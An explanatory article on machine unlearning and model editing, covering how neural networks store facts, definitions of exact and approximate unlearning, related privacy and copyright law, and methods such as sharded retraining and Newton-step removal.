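# Editing and Erasing What a Neural Network Has Learned: Built-in Overrides and Machine Unlearning

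## How a neural network stores what it learns, and why deleting it is hard

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen part of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Model editing, a related practice, changes one fact at a time, such as the name of a country's president. Both are part of the wider question of whether people can alter or delete something a finished deep learning system has learned, either with a procedure applied afterwards or through a control built in beforehand.

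Training a neural network spreads the effect of each example over a great many numbers, and each of those numbers also carries the effects of other examples. This makes deletion harder than in a database, where an administrator can remove a customer's record by deleting one row and leave every other row unchanged.

A person may want her medical history deleted from a model, and in the European Union she has a legal right to erasure. A publisher may object to a model that can recite its novels, and a developer may worry about one that can explain how to culture a pathogen. Deletion could also remove errors, or behaviour that an attacker planted by slipping doctored examples into the training data. In 2015, Cao and Yang argued for deletion in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, citing a system that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker with the model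 and demographic details about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Deleting the patients' files would not have helped, because the model had already learned from them.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, say, an image or a stretch of text cut into pieces called tokens, combines them with its own stored numbers, and outputs other numbers. A language model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they hold everything the network has learned. A small language model today has several billion of them.

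Training sets the network's weights. It usually starts from random values and runs through examples with known answers; for a language model, the answer is the next token of the text. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. In a method called gradient descent, the training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller dataset, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

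A model with only two weights can help show why deletion is hard. The model predicts a number from two inputs, with prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. It is trained on three examples: A has inputs (1, 0) and target 1, B has inputs (0, 1) and target 1, and C has inputs (1, 1) and target 5. No pair of weights fits all three, so gradient descent on the summed loss settles on a compromise, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2.

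Suppose someone asks for C to be removed. A model trained only on A and B would have ended at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Researchers call such a model the retrained reference model and judge unlearning against it. A quicker alternative to retraining is ablation, which switches off part of the network, here by setting w₂ to zero.

| Example | Target | Prediction after training on A, B and C (weights 2, 2) | Prediction after ablation (weights 2, 0) | Prediction after retraining without C (weights 1, 1) |
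|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The ablated model matches the retrained one on C, so testing only C would make the deletion look perfect. But the answer for B has fallen to 0, and the answer for A is still 2 only because training on C raised w₁.

We also cannot tell from the weights alone how much C affected them. If the targets had been 2, 2 and 4, training would have produced the same two weights with no error, and removing C would have required no change. The correct weights after removing C therefore depend on the training data, which the model does not contain.

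Subtracting an example's steps, as recorded in a training log, doesn't fully remove its effect, because each example also changes the steps of all the examples after it. Suppose training starts at (0, 0), moves each weight by a tenth of the gradient, and uses C first and A second. C pushes both weights up to 0.5. The prediction for A is then already 0.5, half the target, so A moves w₁ by only 0.05. Subtracting C's step leaves w₁ at 0.05, while training without C would have left it at 0.1.

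Adding a third weight that responds only to C solves this problem in the toy model, though. Training then settles at 1, 1 and 3, and setting the third weight to zero gives exactly the retrained model. Large networks have plenty of spare weights, but experiments are needed to show whether any of them act like that third one.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "Merkel" can take account of the "Angela" before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to what was there before:

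output = x + a + m, where a is the attention result and m = MLP(x + a).

The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to interpret them. Leaving out some constants, an MLP computes f(x · Kᵀ) · V, where K and V are tables of weights and f is a simple function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of V is a "value" that makes certain next words more likely. A key and its value together form a neuron. If every neuron held one fact, deleting a fact would be nearly as easy as deleting a database entry.

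In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, individual neurons typically responded to several patterns, and each layer combined many neurons to make a prediction. The researchers sampled the keys of 160 neurons and asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found recognisable patterns for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it, so the prediction came from the neurons' combined output.

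One explanation for this overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares such a network to a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron would stand for one concept. The overlap causes some interference, which does little harm when any given concept appears rarely. Much of the evidence comes from very small networks, such as those in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reproduced the neurons with several unrelated meanings that researchers also find in real models. That paper describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but the detailed geometry as much less certain to do so.

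Many researchers still think MLP layers are a main store of facts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence for this as strong. They disagree about how local the storage is. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced which layers a model needs to complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At some layers, they replaced the signals for Merkel's name with signals from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", those layers were dispensable for that fact. Across 2,000 prompts per model, the shortest working route they found averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and it often skipped layers. In roughly 80% of cases, they also found a different route, longer and deeper in the network, that gave the same answer.

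Disabling one layer may therefore fail to delete a fact, because a backup route may remain. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these backups in ordinary operation or only when an experimenter forces them to, but someone trying to recover deleted knowledge can also force the models to use them.

The best evidence for local storage comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place however the prompt is worded. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one for Barack Obama in an early layer. When they multiplied its activity by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 neurons, each matched to a popular entity, 131 passed the same kind of test. The effects were weaker in the six other models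 they tried.

That is a striking amount of control for one neuron, but it doesn't show that the neuron stores the facts. Multiplying its activity by −3 does more than switch it off, because it pushes the signal in the opposite direction. Yona and colleagues themselves describe these neurons as access points. On that reading, the neuron is like an entry in an index, and deleting the entry leaves the page intact. The experiment also changed the neuron's activity while the model was running, not the model's weights.

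### What it costs to train again

The obvious remedy is to remove the unwanted data and retrain the network from scratch. This doesn't require knowing where the network stores each fact, and it is the standard against which other methods are judged, but it is very expensive. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, training a recent frontier language model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. If every person on Earth did one a second, that would take about 400 million years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would pass a billion dollars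 by 2027.

Retraining a model costs much less than developing it did, because most of what a company spends on computing for research goes into experiments that a retraining would not need to repeat. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. A company could therefore retrain once, for a grave enough reason, but it could hardly do so for every deletion request. At Grok 4's price, retraining once a month would cost about $5.9 billion a year.

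### Three families of control

The alternatives that take less computation fall into three families. Developers can prepare before or during training, either by steering chosen knowledge into a part of the network that they can later remove (like the third weight of the toy model, but made on purpose) or by training in a trigger, a special input that switches some behaviour on or off. This requires them to anticipate what they may later want to remove or control. Machine unlearning is applied after training and needs no such preparation. It typically fine-tunes the weights so that the model does worse on the material to be removed (the forget set) while preserving its performance on the material to be kept (the retain set). Model editing is also applied after training, but it changes one fact or association with a small, targeted adjustment to the weights.

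Companies can also stop a model from saying something by adding an output filter, which checks the text and blocks unwanted content before it reaches the user. The filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone who gets hold of them can run the model without it. In *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) count methods that work only on inputs and outputs as unlearning, but rate their forgetting as the least robust of the types they compare. Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs* that add-on modules that hold back unwanted answers have the same weakness, because they leave the underlying parameters intact.

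Refusal training is a less clear case because it changes the weights but can leave the knowledge in place. It fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Some methods called unlearning similarly train the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the forget set. If the knowledge can be recovered with less effort than learning it anew, the method has suppressed it rather than removed it, whatever the method is called.

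Shutting a system down stops everything the model does, useful or harmful, but it doesn't delete what the model has learned as long as a copy of the weights exists.

### From malware detectors to language models

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, which dealt with much smaller systems. One was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining Zozzle without a bad sample that an attacker had added to its training data took more than a day. Cao and Yang's method produced the same result in less than a second.

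They put a layer of sums between the data and the model. Zozzle's classifier depends only on counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a given feature. If the system stores those counts, it can forget a program by subtracting it from each count it contributed to and recomputing a few probabilities. The result is identical to retraining without that program. They called this property completeness, and measured it as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems agree.

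The trick is hard to apply to gradient descent because, as the toy model showed, removing one example may alter every later step. Cao and Yang suggested taking the example's contribution out of the finished model and resuming training from there. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this cut the average number of training rounds from 42 to 2.4. They could argue that this removed the example's influence completely for methods that always settle at the same end point, or for methods where the state left after the removal could have been a starting point for training. A large neural network has many possible end points, and its trained weights look nothing like the random ones it began with, so in practice neither argument applies.

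Later researchers tried to reduce the computation that retraining takes, for example by training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that deleting an item means retraining only one of them. Lizzo and Heck judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language models, because they need a special training pipeline from the start and much more storage. By 2023, researchers working on language models had turned to less exact methods. One of the simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set so that the loss goes up. It often damages the rest of the model as well.

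What people wanted to delete changed too. Cao and Yang knew which record they had to remove. Researchers still know the source in some newer tests, such as TOFU, a 2024 benchmark in which they first teach a model about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. WMDP, from the same year, measures hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its original training. As Li and colleagues note, such knowledge may come from many places in the training data, and there is often no list of documents to delete.

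## Deciding what must be removed and what counts as removed

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide what to remove from the model. The target may be particular training examples, a fact, a capability or a behaviour, and a method that works for one can fail for another.

Suppose a language model has learned that Maria Keller lives at 14 Mill Lane. Three documents in its training data state the address: a tennis club's newsletter, a planning application and an old telephone directory. Two more reveal it when combined. A local newspaper mentions that Keller lives above the village pharmacy, and the pharmacy's website gives its address as 14 Mill Lane.

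### Four possible targets

If Keller objects only to the use of the newsletter, the target is a training example. The developer succeeds if the model becomes like one that was never trained on the newsletter. Such a model would probably still output her address, because the planning application and the directory contain it too.

If the target is a fact, the model should fail to give Keller's address however someone words the question. A tester also has to check whether the model can work out the address from the newspaper and the pharmacy's website. The target might instead be a broader capability, such as finding out where private people live from scattered clues, and a tester would then need to ask about people other than Keller. The target might also be a behaviour, such as giving private addresses to strangers, which a model can stop doing while still knowing the addresses.

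| Target | Example | Test | What a model may still do after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | The newsletter | Compare the model with one trained without the newsletter | Give the address, learned from other documents |
| Fact | Keller's address | Ask for it in many ways, and ask for the clues that imply it | Find other people's addresses |
| Capability | Locating private people from clues | Try it on people who are not in the training data | Repeat addresses it has memorised |
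| Behaviour | Telling strangers private addresses | Make such requests, including persistent and disguised ones | Keep the addresses in its weights |

Researchers who want a model to forget a person, a book or even a bias typically gather or generate texts about it and use those as the forget set, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. This gives the program something definite to work on, but the result depends heavily on which texts the researchers chose.

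That choice can be hard even for a simple request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants her photographs removed from the training data of an image generator. The developer has to decide whether to also remove family photographs, or pictures in which she stands in the background. The choice is even harder for a concept such as Spider-Man. Removing every official image of him would miss pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone wanted.

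### Facts that follow from other facts

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formally defines deep unlearning for cases like Keller's pharmacy. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts the method removes and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure, written Ω(K∖U, R), contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under R. The model has deeply unlearned a fact only if that fact is outside the closure.

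For Keller, this means removing the address and at least one of the two clues. Removing the fact that Keller lives above the pharmacy would affect hardly anyone else, but removing the pharmacy's location would deprive its customers of useful information.

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. One rule derives "Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child" from "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross" and "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" (it ignores stepchildren). A minimal set is a set of facts whose removal is just enough to block every deduction of a given fact. For more than half of the facts they tried, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. They then scored each method on recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, and on accuracy, the share of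 the other facts that survived. When a fact had several minimal sets, they used the one that gave the method the highest recall.

In tests on four models, the most recent of which was Llama 3 8B, four unlearning methods could remove the target fact on its own without much damage. When the goal was to deeply unlearn a single fact, though, they either left too many supporting facts in place or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

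Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) likewise reports that models can reliably infer a removed fact by reasoning across several others. It proposes mapping the connections each model can use, including associations that no one has written down as rules, and then removing a minimal set of facts that breaks every recovery path the search has confirmed. This is more realistic than a fixed list of family rules, although the model could still recover the fact through a path the search missed.

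### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard mathematical definitions apply to training examples. Let D be the full training data, U the part to remove, A the training procedure and M the unlearning procedure. Retraining without U produces the model A(D∖U). Unlearning starts from the trained model A(D) and produces M(A(D), D, U).

Neither procedure gives the same weights every time, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. The definitions therefore compare the probability distributions over the models that each procedure might produce. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as exact if the two distributions are equal. Someone given one of these models could then do no better than chance at guessing which procedure produced it.

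Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P[M(A(D), D, U) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖U) ∈ S] + δ

and also the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped.

The set S can be any group of models that share some property, such as all those that complete "Maria Keller lives at" with the right address. The left side is the probability that unlearning produces a model in that group, and the P on the right is the probability that retraining does. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, the multiplier e^ε is about 1.105, so one probability may exceed the other by about 10.5%. The number δ (delta) allows a small extra difference for rare cases that break this limit. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

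Suppose U contains all five documents, and 1% of retrained models still name the right address by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, between about 0.8% and 1.2% of unlearned models may name it. Now suppose U contains only the newsletter, and 90% of retrained models give the address because they learned it elsewhere. The swapped inequality then requires at least 81% of unlearned models to give it, so a method that erased the address completely would violate the definition.

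So this definition serves someone who objects to the use of her document much better than someone who wants her address removed. Some methods, known as certified removal, come with a proof that they meet such a bound. But Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of them for models that predict labels, such as "cat" or "dog", rather than models that generate text.

Language model researchers usually compare answers instead of weights. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the task as making D(p_u, p*) as small as possible, where p_u is the set of probabilities the unlearned model assigns to its possible answers, p* is the same for the retrained model, and D is now some measure of the distance between them, not the training data. Under this definition, even an instruction added to the user's prompt can count as unlearning. This standard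 is weaker than comparing weights, because two models can give matching answers and still have different weights. The difference may show only when someone fine-tunes them.

### The missing reference model

All of these definitions refer to a retrained model that hardly ever exists, partly because training a frontier language model costs so much. Qiu and colleagues point out that outside auditors usually have no access to the training data, so they could not build this reference model even with enough money. Estimating ε or δ would also take many retrained models, since each is only one draw from the distribution.

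Training separate models on separate portions of the data would reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues note that a developer cannot convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to this scheme.

Researchers avoid this problem in a few ways. In TOFU, the model learns about the invented authors through fine-tuning, so researchers can make a reference model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without some of those authors.

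*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* replaces the comparison with a test of statistical independence that an auditor can run on the model's outputs. It proves that a model satisfies a form of approximate unlearning if it passes this test and stays useful. Qiu and colleagues describe a more common substitute, in which the model should no longer have memorised the forget set but should keep everything else. This substitute can contradict the original standard. If the forget set is Keller's newsletter, a retrained model that still gives her address has unlearned perfectly by the original standard, but a tester who asks it for the address may record a failure.

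### Thudi's argument about weights

Suppose the developer says it has retrained the model without the newsletter and gives the weights to an auditor. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the auditor cannot confirm this from the weights, because different data can lead to the same weights.

Most training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, and two different batches can have the same average. In the toy model with two weights, a first step on example C raised both weights from 0 to 0.5. A batch of two other examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a target of 10 each, has the same average gradient, so it leads to the same weights.

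A dishonest developer could use this to "forge" a training log by replacing every batch that contained the newsletter with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same step. The altered log then describes a training run that never used the newsletter and ends at the weights the model already has. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the newsletter could have produced, the developer has unlearned the newsletter without changing the weights.

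Larger batches make forging easier. If the step for a single example has variance σ² around the average, the step for a random batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch's step differs from the average by r or more is at most σ²/(br²). Two steps within r of the average are within 2r of each other, so when b is large enough, one batch can nearly always replace another.

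Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. For each step that had used a chosen example, they drew random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

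This small test used a small network and forged individual steps to within a tolerance. Thudi and colleagues accept that a stricter check might catch their method, and expect an arms race between forgers and checkers. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of possible data points could replace a given one and produce nearly the same step, so an accidental match is unlikely. But a developer could search for a match instead of relying on chance, and the analysis leaves open whether someone could forge over several steps, with later steps correcting the errors of earlier ones.

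Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to check the unlearning procedure rather than its result. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove it ran a computation without revealing the data. The system includes defences against two known ways of forging.

The argument is convincing for requests about training examples. It matters less if Keller wants the fact itself removed, because a model that readily recites her address still has the information, whatever its log contains. Testers can show that a fact is present by extracting it, but showing that it is absent is much harder because they may not have found the right question.

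### Cooper's argument about outputs

Even an honest developer with a perfect log could not promise Keller that the model will never produce her address. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that removing data does not control what a model can output, because generative models can produce information that was not in their training examples. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

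A user can also supply the missing information. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who enters a person's public details into a model trained on similar people, which then infers that person's health. In Keller's case, a user could paste the newspaper article and the pharmacy's web page into the prompt. The model could then work out where she lives, even if it had not been trained on any of the five documents.

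Their best concrete example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but he appears in some of the personal photographs it includes, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something recognisable. Even the objection that the developers had not really removed Mickey Mouse supports part of the argument, because to remove a popular character, a developer would have to find every trace of it in a huge collection of pictures.

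The phone number is a weaker example. A model with no information about a number might print the right one among millions of equally plausible ones, but the user could not know it was right. Removing all the sources of an arbitrary fact should therefore protect it quite well, at least until someone supplies it in a prompt. Removal protects much less against a capability that a model can build from many unrelated texts. Bogen and colleagues agree that removal may make an unwanted output less likely, but deny that it can guarantee anything.

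### Removal and suppression

If removing data does not control outputs, a developer might try to control them directly. This is suppression, and Bogen and colleagues put most unlearning methods for generative models in this category. They reserve "removal" for methods that keep the data from influencing the weights, or that approximate this with some mathematical assurance.

Ren and colleagues classify methods as removal or suppression according to what their designers intend. Running training backwards on the forget set counts as removal because its purpose is to undo learning. Training a model to refuse or scrambling its internal signals counts as suppression because the designers accept that the knowledge may stay. But Ren and colleagues also cite growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it, so a regulator can infer little about the result from the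 designers' intent.

A stricter standard is based on a method's result, and knowledge counts as removed only if nobody can recover it with less effort than learning it anew would take. A tester can check this with a relearning test, fine-tuning the model to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

Suppression can be the right choice. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while controlling outputs may be enough to keep harmful information from users. But suppression is awkward for privacy, because a filter that blocks Keller's address has to recognise it, so the company may need to keep a copy of the information she asked it to delete.

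### Privacy law and orders to delete

The European right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. It has exceptions for other legal duties and for some research. The article does not mention trained models, and lawyers still disagree about how it applies to them.

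The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed part of this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the request of the Irish regulator. It concluded that a model is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numbers, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting their data directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model.

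This is closer to removing a fact than a training example. If the model gave Keller's address from its training data in response to ordinary questions, it would fail, even if the developer had deleted the newsletter. A good output filter might block those answers, but it would not stop someone from extracting the data from the weights.

The opinion lists techniques that try to "remove or suppress" personal data after training among the voluntary measures a company might take to reduce harm, but it does not prescribe a method of unlearning. If a company processed data unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict processing for a time or order it to erase that data. Where partial erasure is impossible, they can order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. They may consider technical and financial feasibility, and whether the company could correct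 the problem by retraining. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion, notes that deletion may be technically complex for AI models.

European law has sometimes accepted suppression. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results shown in the EU, but not worldwide. As Bogen and colleagues point out, Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information from its storage. A search index is easier to control than a language model, because an operator can find and block each link.

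American regulators have gone further in some cases. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over misleading statements about face recognition and about deleting the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. Deleting the whole model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, avoids having to prove that the model has forgotten something, but it would be a drastic response to one person's request about a large language model.

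California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information under the state's consumer privacy act can exist in AI systems that can output it. Businesses generally have 45 days to answer a deletion request under that act, or up to 90 with an extension. The bill provides no method for deleting one person's information from a trained model in that time.

### Whether a model contains a copy

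Under copyright law, if a model contains a copy of a protected work, blocking the output may not be enough, because the copy in the weights could itself be unlawful. Two courts reached opposite results on this issue in November 2025.

In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an "infringing copy" under English law because the model did not store or reproduce copyrighted works. A week later, the Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court treated the memorised lyrics in the parameters as copies.

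The two cases differed in their evidence as well as in the law. The Munich court had recognisable lyrics as evidence, from which it could infer that the weights contained the information. Under its approach, suppressing the lyrics would leave the copy in the weights. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither settles how much of a work a model must be able to reproduce before it contains a copy.

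A company might also use unlearning as evidence, by retraining a model without a plaintiff's work and arguing that the work did not cause the original output if the new model still produces something similar. Bogen and colleagues consider this argument wrong, because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. A different output may not show that the work was the cause either, since training is random enough that two models trained on the same data can give different outputs.

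### Promises to unlearn music

Some of these questions arise in contracts between musicians and AI companies. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article for the music trade site Hypebot, describes developers who assure musicians that they can remove songs from a model later. Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who has set up an online collection of research on the subject, calls this promise practically fiction. He also warns that an agreement to leave a song out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten it.

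Houghton's warning is sound, but he presents only the critics' side, names no company and reports no test of any product. A company could keep such a promise if it were willing to pay to retrain the model without the song. Anyone offering to unlearn a song should therefore specify whether they mean the recording, the melody or the artist's style, and whether they will retrain the model, fine-tune it or only filter its output.

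## Erasure that comes with a proof

Researchers have looked for methods of provable erasure that take less computation than retraining the whole model. Some methods come with a proof that a training example has no influence left, and others with a proof that any remaining influence is too small to detect. Another comes with a proof that a certain kind of classifier can no longer detect a concept in the network's internal signals.

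### Retraining one part at a time

Retraining takes less computation if each example affects only a small part of the system. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known scheme of this kind, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 equal parts called shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. To label a new image, each of the 20 models predicts a label, and the system uses the most common one.

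When someone asks the developer to delete an example, only the model for that example's shard needs retraining, because the example never affected the other 19 models. This takes about a twentieth of the original computation. The result has the same probability distribution as a fresh run of the whole scheme without the example, so the unlearning is exact.

Dividing each shard into slices saves a little more retraining. Suppose the developer uses four slices per shard. They train on slice 1 and save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, then continue on slices 1 and 2 and save again, then on slices 1 to 3 and save again, and finally on all four. If the unwanted example is in slice 3, they return to the checkpoint saved after slice 2 and repeat the last two stages without the example. The four stages use 1, 2, 3 and 4 slices of data, so they repeat 7 of the 10 units of work. On average,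 a deletion requires repeating 75% of the shard's training. With more slices, the average falls towards two-thirds but never below it, and each slice adds a checkpoint to store.

Sharding saves less retraining when many deletion requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random on S shards, a given shard receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

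| Requests handled together | Expected share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A company that collects 50 requests and handles them together would redo nearly all of its training, so it would save little compared with retraining one ordinary model once. Handling them one at a time would mean redoing a twentieth of the training 50 times, which adds up to two and a half full trainings. An ordinary model would need 50 full retrainings if the company had to act on every request immediately.

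Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gain from sharding disappears at around three requests per shard. They cite evidence that people ask for the deletion of only about one record in a million, but the gain depends on the number of requests rather than their share of the data. With a billion records, that rate would mean 1,000 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards if the company handled them together. A developer who knows which people are most likely to ask could put their data into a few small shards, although Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the predictions less fair.

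More shards would reduce the computation needed for each deletion, but each model would learn from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the system lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks. It handled 8 deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. On the much harder ImageNet task, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each shard contained only about 64 pictures per category. The share of photographs with the correct label among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, and the system handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

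Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this loss by starting each model from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it on another set of pictures. With 10 shards, top-five accuracy then fell by less than one percentage point. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because the method removes nothing from the starting network.

Another drawback for language models is that 20 models would have to run for every answer. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that more shards increase the computation needed for both training and use. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes an alternative for models with billions of parameters, in which a developer with a single model replays its recorded training without the deleted example.

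### Subtracting one example

For some simple models, a developer can avoid retraining almost entirely. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, estimate where retraining without an example would take the weights and move them there in one step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained weights, and Δ is the gradient of the removed example's loss at those weights. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, which measures how quickly that loss's gradient changes as the weights change. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example leaves a gradient that would move the weights, and dividing it by the curvature estimates how far. This is called a Newton step, after Newton's method for finding the lowest point of a curve.

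For example, a model might have one weight, w, predict w for every input, and use half the squared error as its loss. Trained on the values 1, 2 and 6, it settles at their average, 3. To remove the 6, the developer computes its gradient, 3 − 6 = −3. Each remaining example has a curvature of 1, so their total curvature, H, is 2 and the new weight is 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. Retraining on 1 and 2 would give the same weight, since 1.5 is their average. The same step takes the earlier toy model with two weights from (2, 2) to (1, 1) when the developer removes example C.

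The step is exact in these cases because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. With most other losses, the curvature varies. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient has an allergy as 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and eight of the ten patients in its training data have the allergy. With the standard loss for probabilities, training settles at w = 1.386, which corresponds to 80%. The Newton step then has a small error, whose size depends on which patients' data is removed.

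| Patient removed | Weight after retraining | Weight after the Newton step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with the allergy | 1.253 | 1.247 | 0.005 |
| One without the allergy | 2.079 | 1.942 | 0.138 |

The error is about 26 times as large for the patient without the allergy, who is less typical. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped handwritten 3s and 8s had the most influence on the weights, which made them harder to remove than ordinary ones.

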